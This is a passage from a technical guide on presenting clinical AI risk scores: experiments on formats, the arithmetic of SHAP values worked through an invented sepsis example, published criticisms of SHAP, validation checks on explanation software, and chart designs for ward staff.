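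In a companion paper comparing the rounds, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) found that clinicians were more accurate with any version of the AI than without it. Adding probabilities to the diagnosis did not significantly change clinicians' accuracy (+0.005, p = 0.835) or trust (−0.049, p = 0.543), but they rated the AI as less accurate (−0.321, p = 0.011). When the display also marked the tumour, clinicians' accuracy was 7.3 points lower than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.005). In the last round it was 6.8 points lower (p = 0.009), decisions took longer, and clinicians found the AI harder to understand. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest display did best overall, but it also came first, before the clinicians had a chance to tire.

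The two papers evidently describe the same experiment, since they have the same participants and several of their starting values match to three decimal places. They should count as one piece of evidence. The sample is small, but Gambetti and colleagues found that most such studies have fewer than 25 clinicians.

### Probabilities compared with written explanations

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) directly compared probabilities with explanations written by a large language model. The participants were university students in science and engineering, not clinicians. In the main visual experiment, 100 students each worked on ten puzzles, finding the missing panel of a pattern. The AI's suggestion was right for six of the ten.

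Students without AI got 24.6% right, and those who saw only the AI's suggestion got 53.5%. Accuracy was 57.0% with a written explanation, 55.0% with a heatmap and 60.5% with the probability of every option. Accuracy differed more between formats when the AI was wrong. Students shown probabilities found the right answer in 30 of 80 such cases, while those shown written explanations did so in 13 of 80.

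In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues reported that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and better recovery from AI errors than explanations did. In the current version, they report no significant differences between the support formats and describe the advantage of probabilities as only descriptive. The more cautious reading is right because the overall test compared all the groups at once, including the students without AI, so it could be significant even if probabilities were no better than explanations.

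In a smaller experiment, 27 students saw the AI's suggestion first and then the explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the suggestion and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

The order of the formats reversed when 80 students answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. They got 72.5% right with explanations written by the language model, 55.5% with explanations written by experts, 48.5% with the suggestion alone and 47.0% with probabilities. (The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one of the two is probably a copying error.) One likely reason for the reversal is that the language model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so students had no cue to look again. The probabilities were more spread out in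 the visual puzzles.

Written explanations may not help on a ward, even though medicine also involves reasoning in words. A logic question contains everything a student needs to check the argument, but the sepsis screen leaves out the salbutamol. A nurse could therefore read a fluent explanation, find no fault in it and still be misled.

### Withholding the score

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened under a simple rule for the visual puzzles. The rule used the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the student's answer otherwise. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. However, the calculation reused those students' answers, and nobody worked under the rule. People might answer differently if they knew that their answer would be used instead of the AI's.

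The same rule would work badly for sepsis. Withholding every score between 30% and 70% would hide the example patient's 35%, even though that patient's risk is more than four times the average. It is better to withhold a score when data are missing, as in Epic's advice about the first hour without a blood count, or when the patient is unlike those in the training data.

Staff may take a blank space to mean that the patient is safe. When a score is missing, the screen should give the reason, such as "No score: blood count missing", and the hospital should tell staff to assess the patient as they would without the tool.

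### Accuracy on similar past cases

Another option is to tell the clinician how often the AI was right on similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article addressed to physicians, recommends this based on a study by Behzad and colleagues with 272 participants. The participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians, and they guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

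The AI was right for 32 of the 40 people in the main task. One group worked without it, and a second saw only its predictions. A third saw the predictions after being told that the AI was 80% accurate. The fourth saw each prediction with a confidence score, and the fifth saw each prediction with the AI's accuracy on similar people. To find similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions, to sort cases by whether the AI tended to get them right or wrong.

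| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, which the researchers recruited separately. The confidence score did at least as well as the figure for similar people.

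The researchers deliberately chose the AI's eight errors so that both figures, the confidence score and the accuracy on similar people, were low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. When the figure was low, people who saw it were less likely to follow the wrong prediction than those who saw no figure. When it was high, a confidence score multiplied the odds of following the wrong prediction by 2.8 and accuracy on similar people multiplied them by 1.9, but the difference between these two groups was not significant. The abstract of *Beyond Confidence Scores* describes accuracy on similar people as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. In the original data, people who saw this figure were more likely to follow such errors than those who saw no figure, though perhaps less likely than those who saw a confidence score.

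The idea could still be useful in medicine, because patients with the same score can differ in ways that matter. In the invented silent run, 22% of patients in the example patient's group had sepsis, but only 3 of the 60 given repeated salbutamol had it. A line with that count would give the doctor a reason to doubt the score. As with separate calibration curves, this needs enough patients and a usable record of the drug. The count should also come from patients whose data the developer did not use for training, since the income model was right for 90% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones.

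### A screen for the example patient

A reasonable first design would show "Sepsis risk 35%, average ward patient 8%" and, below it, a count from the hospital's own records, such as "70 of the last 200 patients with a score near this one had sepsis". If the hospital has a fixed response to scores above 30%, a colour can mark them, but it should appear beside the number. The argument for this design is mostly arithmetical, since it keeps the detail that bands and labels lose and avoids confusing risk with odds.

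The experiments give firmer support to checking that a confidence score is accurate than to any way of presenting it. In both the income study and the logic-puzzle study with verbal labels, people followed wrong advice more readily when it came with high confidence. A designer with limited time should therefore work on calibration before wording.

It is not yet known whether ward staff would decide better with a frequency than with a percentage, or whether intervals and conformal sets would help them, because none of the experiments above tested those formats on clinicians. The experiments used single images, puzzles or income records, whereas a sepsis score can change every 15 minutes while a nurse looks after several patients. Staff on a night shift might not read the extra line of text, and the hospital will need to watch its own staff use the screen to find out.

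## Computing SHAP values and checking them

Below the example patient's predicted risk of 35%, a screen may show which inputs raised it above the ward average of 8%. SHAP values divide that difference among lactate, respiratory rate and blood pressure. The arithmetic is short with three inputs, but the result depends on choices that the plot rarely shows.

### Shapley's rule for three inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. For a prediction, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. To apply the rule, a developer needs an output for every combination of inputs, including none. The sepsis model can't run on lactate alone, so the software keeps the patient's lactate, takes the other two values from a patient in a reference group, and runs the model on the combined values. It does this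 for every patient in the group and averages the outputs in log-odds. The table gives invented results, to one decimal place.

| Inputs taken from the patient | Average output (log-odds) | As a risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.4 | 8% |
| Lactate | −1.4 | 20% |
| Respiratory rate | −1.8 | 14% |
| Blood pressure | −2.6 | 7% |
| Lactate and rate | −0.4 | 40% |
| Lactate and pressure | −1.6 | 17% |
| Rate and pressure | −2.0 | 12% |
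| All three | −0.6 | 35% |

Lactate contributes 1.0 if it is added first, moving the output from −2.4 to −1.4. It contributes 1.4 if it is added after the respiratory rate, because this model gives extra weight to a high lactate in a patient who is breathing fast. Shapley's rule averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

| Order | Lactate | Rate | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, rate, pressure | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
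| Lactate, pressure, rate | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Rate, lactate, pressure | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Rate, pressure, lactate | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Pressure, lactate, rate | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Pressure, rate, lactate | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

The general formula does the same without listing the orders:

SHAP value of input i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

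Here n is the number of inputs, S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v is the output from the first table. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For lactate, the four sets are none, rate, pressure, and both:

(1/3 × 1.0) + (1/6 × 1.4) + (1/6 × 1.0) + (1/3 × 1.4) = 1.2

The three values add up to +1.8, which raises the log-odds from −2.4 to −0.6 and the risk from 8% to 35%. SHAP splits the extra 0.4 for having a high lactate and fast breathing together equally between the two, so the bars don't show that the model responded to the combination.

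Shapley's rule is the only one that shares out the whole payoff and meets three conditions (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). First, two inputs that always contribute the same amount get equal values. Second, an input that never contributes gets zero. Third, if two models are added together, so are their values. (Lundberg and Lee thought the first condition followed from another of theirs, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample.) This uniqueness is the main argument for SHAP, but it applies only once the eight outputs in the first table are fixed. A developer can fill in that table in several ways, and each gives different bars.

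### The reference group

Suppose the developer keeps the same model and patient but compares the patient only with ward patients who also had a lactate of 4.1 and otherwise resemble the rest of the ward. With no inputs from the patient, the average output is now −1.4, because everyone in the group already has the high lactate. Adding the patient's lactate changes nothing, while the respiratory rate always adds 1.0.

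| | All ward patients | Ward patients with a lactate of 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.4 (8%) | −1.4 (20%) |
| Lactate | +1.2 | 0 |
| Respiratory rate | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Blood pressure | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Prediction | −0.6 (35%) | −0.6 (35%) |

Both columns are correct. The left column shows why this patient has a higher score than the average ward patient, and the right column shows why the score is higher than for other patients with the same lactate. A doctor who saw the right column without a label might conclude that the model had not used the lactate.

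The bars also change gradually as the reference group changes. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the values for a reference group are the average of the values computed against each of its members. An even mixture of the two groups would therefore give a baseline of −1.9, +0.6 for lactate and +0.9 for respiratory rate. A hospital that updates its reference group every winter will change its plots even if the model stays the same.

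### Inputs that rise and fall together

Patients with a high lactate often breathe fast. The calculation so far does not account for this, because it combines the patient's lactate with respiratory rates from any of the reference patients. Researchers call this the interventional treatment of absent inputs. The conditional treatment instead uses respiratory rates only from patients with a similar lactate.

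Suppose the conditional treatment raises the output for lactate alone from −1.4 to −1.0 and the output for rate alone from −1.8 to −1.2, and blood pressure is unrelated to either input. Lactate then adds 1.4 if it comes before the rate and 0.8 if it comes after, which averages 1.1. The rate adds 1.2 if it comes before lactate and 0.6 if it comes after, which averages 0.9. The two bars are now closer in length because each input gets some credit for the information it carries about the other.

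This sharing can extend to inputs that the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) built a model from a US health survey of 25,535 people. It used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input to the model, but when they included it in the explanation, the conditional method gave it credit, while the interventional method gave it zero.

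Kumar and colleagues show that a duplicate input can also change the bars. Suppose the sepsis model receives a second lactate reading that always equals the first. Their conditional formulas then give 0.6 to each lactate reading and 0.8 to the respiratory rate, so the rate now has the longest bar even though the patient's prediction is unchanged. Adding the two lactate bars gives 1.2 instead of the original 1.1, so a developer who wants one bar for lactate must treat the readings as one input before computing the SHAP values.

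The interventional method has a different weakness. It gives the model combinations of values that no real patient could have. If a model uses systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, the software may combine this patient's systolic pressure with another patient's mean, producing a mean above the systolic. The training data contain no such patients, so the model's output for them is arbitrary, but it still affects the bars. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair.

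A paper that reports "SHAP values" may not make clear which treatment of absent inputs it used. According to Kumar and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, is interventional in practice because it draws the absent inputs as if they were independent of the others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another option, in which the values depend on the developer's beliefs about which inputs cause which, even for a simple linear model.

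Correlation also affects training. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either, and chance may decide which. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to a single model, stay stable when the model is retrained, and rank every input. For two interchangeable inputs, retraining reverses the order half the time. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. It is a preprint. Its rankings are averaged over a whole data set, so the 68% does not show how often the bars in one patient's SHAP plot would swap.

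### Missing values and sampling error

An input that the SHAP calculation leaves out is different from a value that nobody measured. If the example patient had no lactate result, the hospital's software might fill in a typical value before running the model. The prediction would then be roughly 12%, the figure for rate and pressure alone, and the lactate bar would be close to zero. A patient with a measured, normal lactate could have the same short bar, so the plot needs to mark the filled-in value as "not measured".

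Other models learn from whether a test result is missing, as in the earlier example of a lactate test ordered at three in the morning, so the bar labelled "lactate" may partly reflect the decision to order the test. If most of the reference group never had the test, filled-in values also affect the baseline.

Calculating SHAP values exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs have 8 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, and each combination needs an average over the reference group. KernelSHAP instead estimates the values by weighted regression on a sample of combinations, so a different sample can give different bars for the same patient. TreeSHAP, a faster method, uses the structure of models built from decision trees.

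The reference group is usually a sample too. If the log-odds of ward patients have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.12. The patient's own prediction stays at −0.6, so any error in the baseline changes the bars. An error of 0.12 is small compared with the lactate bar of 1.2 but large compared with the blood pressure bar of 0.2, so a developer should give little weight to a bar that short.

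### What a SHAP value does not mean

A bar of +1.2 for lactate reflects an association with sepsis that the model learned from past records. It does not mean that lactate causes sepsis, since lactate is mostly a sign of trouble elsewhere in the body. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call confusing such associations with causes a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

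The bar also does not mean that lowering the lactate would lower the patient's risk. If salbutamol raised the lactate, it will fall as the drug wears off, and the model's estimate will probably fall with it, but the patient's actual chance of having an infection will not change. This is more dangerous when the patient is septic, because a treatment that lowered lactate without treating the infection would make the patient look safer on the screen.

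A positive SHAP value does not necessarily mean that increasing the input would increase the model's output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the SHAP value is +2, but 2 is the highest possible output and any change in x would lower it. A sepsis model's output could similarly peak and then fall as breathing rate increases if its training records included many people with extremely fast breathing from asthma, few of whom had sepsis.

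And as the asthma case showed, correct bars are no evidence that the prediction is right.

### Formal criticisms and replies

Some critics fault the method as well as its readers. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley's rule suits models that add up separate effects and can be uninformative for others. If a model multiplies three independent inputs that each average zero, values of 1, 2 and 10 give an output of 20, and SHAP assigns each input 6.7 despite their different sizes. The output averages zero unless all three inputs are known, so SHAP splits the 20 equally. This example is extreme, because many clinical risk models are closer to addition in log-odds, but the half-shares of 0.4 in the sepsis plot come from the same averaging.

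Chen and colleagues, who include SHAP's developers, argue that the interventional and conditional versions each have their own use, in reply to criticism that the two conflict. They call the interventional version "true to the model" and say it suits a bank explaining why its model refused a loan. They say a biologist who cares more about genes than about any particular model should use the conditional version, which they call "true to the data".

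They tested both claims. For loan applicants, they replaced inputs with their averages, largest SHAP value first, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional values than with conditional ones. For leukaemia, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional values recovered more of the 40 than interventional ones did. The loan result is less impressive than it looks because the model was linear in log-odds, and for such a model an interventional value is by definition the change from replacing an input with its average.

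A ward display explains one model's score, so the interventional version is the natural choice, as long as the developer checks for combinations of values that no real patient could have. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a way to combine the two versions. But neither this method nor the reply by Chen and colleagues makes it safe to infer from a positive bar that a higher value of that feature would raise the risk.

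Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show how unsafe that inference is. Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method with two properties. The method's values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, and when a model is a sum of separate effects, the method explains each effect on its own. Suppose someone uses the lactate bar to judge whether the model's output rises or falls as lactate moves slightly above 4.1. If they know only that the model belongs to a flexible class, such as neural networks, the theorem implies that they cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss.

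The reason is easiest to see in a model with lactate as its only input. Its SHAP value is the output at 4.1 minus the average output over the reference group. A developer could bend the model's curve so that it rises, falls or stays flat near 4.1, then adjust the curve far away from 4.1 to bring the average back to where it was. The SHAP value would be the same in all three cases. (Caraker and colleagues misstate the theorem as proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP itself has both.)

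Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about every possible model might not matter for the models people train. They trained small neural networks on five sets of tabular data and three of images, ten networks for each, and used the attributions to guess how the output would respond to a change in an input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. On some of the tabular data, simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, did much better. None of the data sets held hospital records, and a simpler model would be easier to interpret, since the SHAP bars for a linear model do show the direction of the response.

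They suggest testing the model directly instead. A developer who wants to know how the sepsis model responds to lactate can rerun it with lactate values of 3.5, 4.5 and 5.0, leaving the other inputs unchanged. This takes only three runs, but the number grows quickly as more inputs are changed together. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model responds to any of ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs. The results still describe only the model, because the patient's actual lactate hasn't changed.

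The theorem doesn't affect SHAP's original purpose, since the bars still divide the difference between 8% and 35% by a known rule. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) dispute that purpose too, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of inputs whose values, when fixed, guarantee the prediction. They show that exact Shapley values can give a relevant input zero and an irrelevant one a larger value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

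*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a small decision tree with three inputs. Whenever the first input equals 1, the output is 1, so the first input alone determines the output for a case with the values 1, 1 and 2. Yet its SHAP value for that case is 0, while the other two inputs get +0.08 and −0.5. Adding the first input before the others lowers the average output from 1.42 to 1, but adding it after the third raises the average from 0.5 to 1, and the weighted average of all such changes is exactly zero. A display that hid short bars would therefore hide the only input that mattered.

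Relevance in this logical sense and a share of the difference from average are separate quantities, so they need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this objection and argues that a zero for a decisive input would mislead people however the values are read. That claim is too strong, because a reader who knows that the zero is an average of rises and falls that cancel out would not be misled, although few ward staff will know this. In the example, the output also jumps between 0, 1, 4 and 7 as the inputs change. A sepsis model whose risk rises steadily with lactate could not produce that kind of cancellation.

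*The Explanation Game* (2025) and the paper by Létoffé and colleagues trace the fault to the averages in the first table rather than to Shapley's rule itself, which Huang and Marques-Silva no longer blame. Both papers propose replacing the averages with a measure of whether the chosen inputs guarantee the prediction. In the decision tree, the first input would then get all the credit. For a risk score, someone must first decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that the corrected values are also hard to compute for several types of model. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) argues that if a score always gives irrelevant inputs zero, it cannot be quick to compute in general, even for very simple classes of model.

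*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) makes a more practical proposal. The provider should test how the explanation behaves for similar patients and state plainly which conclusions the bars can support. This is needed because, according to an earlier proof, attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models, and a user cannot tell from the attributions whether a model is simple enough. Giving this work to the people who can run the model seems right, since a nurse cannot find out whether the bars would change if the lactate were 4.3.

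### Why methods disagree

Two methods can give different answers for the same prediction without either having made a mistake. The sepsis example already contains three.

| Method | Lactate | Rate | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the input to the baseline | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average over all orders (SHAP) | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Remove the input from the full set | +1.4 | +1.0 | −0.2 |

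They give the same ranking here and differ only in size. A method based on the model's slope could produce a different ranking as well. If the model's predicted risk levels off above a lactate of 4, a slight change from 4.1 makes no difference to the prediction, so lactate gets an attribution near zero.

Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to five choices: how a method represents an absent input, what it compares the case with, which route it follows from the comparison to the case, which nearby cases it tries, and what quantity it passes back through a network. They think it is usually pointless to ask which method is correct without stating these choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Their point applies only to methods that work as intended, so a difference between bars that arises because one program used too small a sample is still an error.

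Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians, who were not much concerned when two methods explained an accurate alert differently. The alerts came from a model that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. For one patient, one method missed the vital sign that later triggered the score. For a second patient, both methods included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

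Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient alongside everything else they knew. Three said different explanations could lead to the same decision, and a senior doctor compared this to separate pieces of evidence supporting one conclusion. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them. The senior doctor said information out of context could make them "less certain".

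When clinicians did prefer one explanation, they tended to choose the one that matched their own thinking. A neonatal doctor favoured a method because "it fits with my ground truth", and 12 of the 14 linked such agreement to trust. Such agreement tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it reflects how the model reached its prediction. The study's own standard has a similar weakness, because explanations were judged by whether they named the vital sign that later triggered the score. A model that gives hours of warning may have based its prediction on something else, so an explanation that missed the vital sign could have been the more faithful one.

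The clinicians' tolerance makes sense if an alert only sends someone to the bedside. That tolerance would be riskier if staff used the bars to decide whether to believe the alert. Interviews that used only correct alerts can't settle that question.

### Checks before anyone draws a plot

The developer should start by adding up the bars. If −2.4, +1.2, +0.8 and −0.2 do not sum to −0.6, something is wrong with the software. Passing this check proves little, because swapping the SHAP values for lactate and blood pressure would leave the total unchanged.

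A model with known logic is a better test of the software. Chen and colleagues used the formula x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with every input set to 1 and averages of 0. If the inputs are independent, the correct SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. A hospital can do the same with its own records by writing a mock risk score that adds 0.4 to the log-odds for each mmol/L of lactate. If the reference group averages 1.6, the example patient's lactate bar should be 0.4 × (4.1 − 1.6) = +1.0. The mock score should ignore at least one input that is correlated with lactate. If that input still gets a bar, the software either uses the conditional treatment or has a fault. The score should also include one combination effect, because a purely additive score cannot reveal mistakes in how the software divides a combined effect between inputs.

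Nobody knows the right values for the real model in advance, but a removal test can show whether the bars reflect what the model uses. The developer replaces one input at a time with values from the reference group and records the change in output. In the example, replacing the lactate lowers the average output from −0.6 to −2.0, or from 35% to 12%. Replacing the respiratory rate lowers it to 17%, and replacing the blood pressure raises it to 40%. These changes match the bars in order and direction but not in size, because removing either the lactate or the respiratory rate also removes their whole joint effect.

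Over many patients, removing the inputs with the longest bars should change the output more than removing inputs at random. This test tends to favour SHAP, which fills in missing inputs the same way, and it creates the same impossible patients. The test is worth repeating with replacement values taken only from similar patients. The developer can also rerun the model with slightly higher and lower values of each input to find cases where a positive bar would wrongly suggest that raising the input raises the output.

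The last check is whether the SHAP values are stable, and each source of variation needs its own test. Rerunning the software with a different random seed shows the error from sampling combinations of features, and drawing a new reference group shows how much the baseline matters. To see the effect of training, the developer has to retrain the model on resampled records, as Riley and colleagues did for risk estimates, and recompute the same patients' SHAP values each time. Caraker and colleagues use five retrained models to detect unstable rankings and at least 25 to average out the instability, which cut ranking reversals to below 1% in their tests.

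If the patient's respiratory rate had a longer bar than lactate in 8 of 25 retrained models, the hospital could show both inputs without ranking them, or it could use the average log-odds of all 25 models as its prediction. The averaged bars would explain that prediction exactly, because when models are added together, their SHAP values add too. If the hospital used only one of the 25 models for its prediction, the averaged bars would look steadier but would not explain the score on the screen.

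## Drawing SHAP values for clinicians

The example patient's SHAP values, in log-odds, are +1.2 for lactate, +0.8 for respiratory rate and −0.2 for blood pressure, added to a baseline of −2.4. A developer can show these values in several kinds of chart or describe them in a sentence, and clinicians can misread each format in different ways.

### Four ways to draw three numbers

A force plot puts all the SHAP values on one horizontal line. Pink segments push the prediction up, blue segments push it down, and the two colours meet at the prediction. For the example patient, respiratory rate would run from −2.6 to −1.8 and lactate from −1.8 to −0.6, both in pink. Blood pressure would follow in blue, from −0.6 to −0.4. A reader can quickly see that the inputs raising the risk outweigh the one lowering it, and the plot is shallow enough to fit in one row of a patient list. But the pink band starts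 slightly below the baseline, so a reader could mistake its left end for the average patient's prediction.

*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles, that estimates the risk that a patient's quality of life is poor. The first version used a force plot to explain each prediction. The team sent it to all 28 staff of a Dublin clinic, and eight answered a survey. Their answers showed some uncertainty about the explanation, so the team replaced the force plot with a bar chart and added a sentence about each input. The eight judged only the first version, so the survey can't show that the bar chart is clearer.

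A waterfall plot draws the bars as steps. It starts at −2.4, rises to −1.2 with lactate and to −0.4 with respiratory rate, then falls to −0.6 with blood pressure. Of the four versions, it shows most clearly how the average patient's risk becomes this patient's risk. However, the intermediate values look like predictions. After the lactate step the plot is at −1.2, or 23%, but the model's average output given only the patient's lactate was −1.4, or 20%. The difference is the half of the joint effect of lactate and fast breathing that SHAP assigns to lactate. Staff may also read the steps as a sequence of events and think the lactate rose before the breathing quickened.

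In a ranked bar chart, all the bars start from the same vertical line, which makes their lengths easy to compare. Here, lactate and respiratory rate point right and blood pressure points left. The chart leaves out the baseline and the prediction, so the screen has to show those separately. A hurried reader may also mistake the longest bar for the most abnormal result or the thing to treat first.

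SHAP values could also be written as text: "The estimated sepsis risk is 35%, compared with 8% for the average ward patient. The lactate of 4.1 raised the estimate most, then the respiratory rate of 28. The blood pressure of 118 lowered it slightly." Clinicians don't have to learn how to read this, and a nurse can repeat it over the phone. However, it doesn't show the relative sizes of the contributions, and wording matters more than in a chart. "Raised the estimate" describes the model, whereas "raised the risk" sounds like a statement about the patient's body. Antoniadi and colleagues changed "increasing the probability" to "increasing the risk", which probably reads more naturally but comes closer to a claim about causes.

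### Plots of the whole population

The beeswarm plot may be the most familiar SHAP plot from research papers. It has a row for each input, and each row has a dot for each patient. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's measurement was high or low. On a beeswarm of the whole ward, the example patient would appear as an unmarked dot at +1.2 in the lactate row and another at +0.8 in the respiratory rate row, with nothing to connect the two.

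A plot that ranks inputs by their average effect across patients helps a hospital committee check whether the model generally relies on sensible inputs, but it doesn't show a nurse why a particular patient has a high score. For example, an input that adds 2.0 to the log-odds for one patient in 100 and nothing for the others has an average effect of 0.02. That would put it near the bottom of the ranking, even though it could matter more for that one patient than all the other inputs combined.

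Researchers still often present only the population view, which ranks inputs over all patients. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found explanation methods in 64 studies of sepsis models for intensive care, but they were usually rankings of this kind. Few of the studies linked an explanation to a treatment decision or to what clinicians did.

Population plots can also lead researchers to use causal language. *Systemic immune dysregulation and local barrier failure as predictors of septic shock*, a study of people with appendicitis, credits good nutritional status with "a substantial protective effect" in the text beside its beeswarm plot. The plot shows only that the model predicted lower risks for better-nourished patients.

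A developer who wants to offer clinicians the population view can hide it behind a button, as the second version of the ALS tool does.

### The unit problem

SHAP bars add up when drawn in log-odds, but few ward staff think in log-odds. Labelling the bars in percentage points creates another problem, because the same change in log-odds is a different number of points depending on the starting risk. The order in which the bars are drawn therefore changes their labels, even though the model and the SHAP values stay the same. If lactate comes first, its +1.2 raises the risk by 15 points, from 8% to 23%. If it comes after respiratory rate, the same +1.2 raises the risk by 23 points, from 17% to 40%.

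| Unit | Start | Lactate | Respiratory rate | Blood pressure | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2.4 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Points, lactate drawn first | 8% | +15 | +17 | −5 | 35% |
| Points, rate drawn first | 8% | +23 | +8 | −5 | 35% |
| Odds multipliers | 0.09 | × 3.3 | × 2.2 | × 0.8 | 0.55 |
| SHAP computed on the probability | 8% | +18 | +12 | −3 | 35% |

With lactate first, respiratory rate even appears to matter more, at 17 points against 15, although its bar is a third shorter. (Rounding leaves the third row one point short. A real screen should adjust its figures so that they add up, or staff will wonder what is missing.)

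Odds multipliers avoid the problem of order, since multiplication gives the same result in any order. Prescience, the anaesthesia system described earlier, used them. But readers may again confuse odds with risk and multiply a risk of 40% by 3.3, which gives an impossible 132%.

Another solution is to calculate SHAP values on probabilities from the start. Applying Shapley's rule to the risks listed in the previous section for each combination of inputs gives +18, +12 and −3 points (last row of the table). These take the risk from 8% to 35%, whatever order they are added in. They are the easiest numbers to explain to a clinician, but the same evidence looks weak in patients whose risk is very low or very high. For example, a step of +1.2 in log-odds adds 2 points at a risk of 1%, 15 points at 8% and 7 points at 90%. The developer also has to recompute the bars after any recalibration, even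 a constant shift in log-odds.

The baseline depends on whether the SHAP software works in log-odds or probabilities. The 8% is the risk of a patient with average log-odds. The average of all the patients' risks is higher, because a few very ill patients pull it up. If the ward's log-odds follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 1.2 assumed earlier, the average risk is about 13%. Software that works in probabilities would start its plot there, and its bars would cover 22 percentage points instead of 27. The figure labelled "average ward patient" on the screen should be the one where the plot starts.

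The developer can also leave out the numbers and show only the bars. Lactate's bar would be one and a half times as long as respiratory rate's and six times as long as blood pressure's. This works only if the scale is the same for every patient. Suppose another patient's values are a tenth as large, at +0.12, +0.08 and −0.02. That patient's risk is about 10%, barely above average, but software that stretches the bars to fill the box would draw the same picture as for the patient at 35%.

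Published papers use different units for SHAP values, so readers don't learn a single convention from them. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* gives the values as parts of the predicted probability, while *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* gives them in log-odds. A value of +0.3 means an increase of 30 percentage points in the first paper and at most 7 or 8 in the second.

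For a ward screen, unnumbered bars on a fixed scale are probably the safest first view, with the 35% and the 8% written beside them. Staff who want more detail could open the version in points. This advice could be wrong, because experiments on plot formats have varied the shape and content more than the unit.

### How many inputs to show

A SHAP plot with three bars fits on any screen, but real models have more inputs. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) describe a model that uses 146 inputs to predict deaths in a children's intensive care unit. They showed possible SHAP displays to focus groups of intensive care nurses and doctors, who preferred those that took less effort to process and wanted supporting information to help them interpret the plot. The clinicians' needs varied with their role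 and how much they knew about predictive models.

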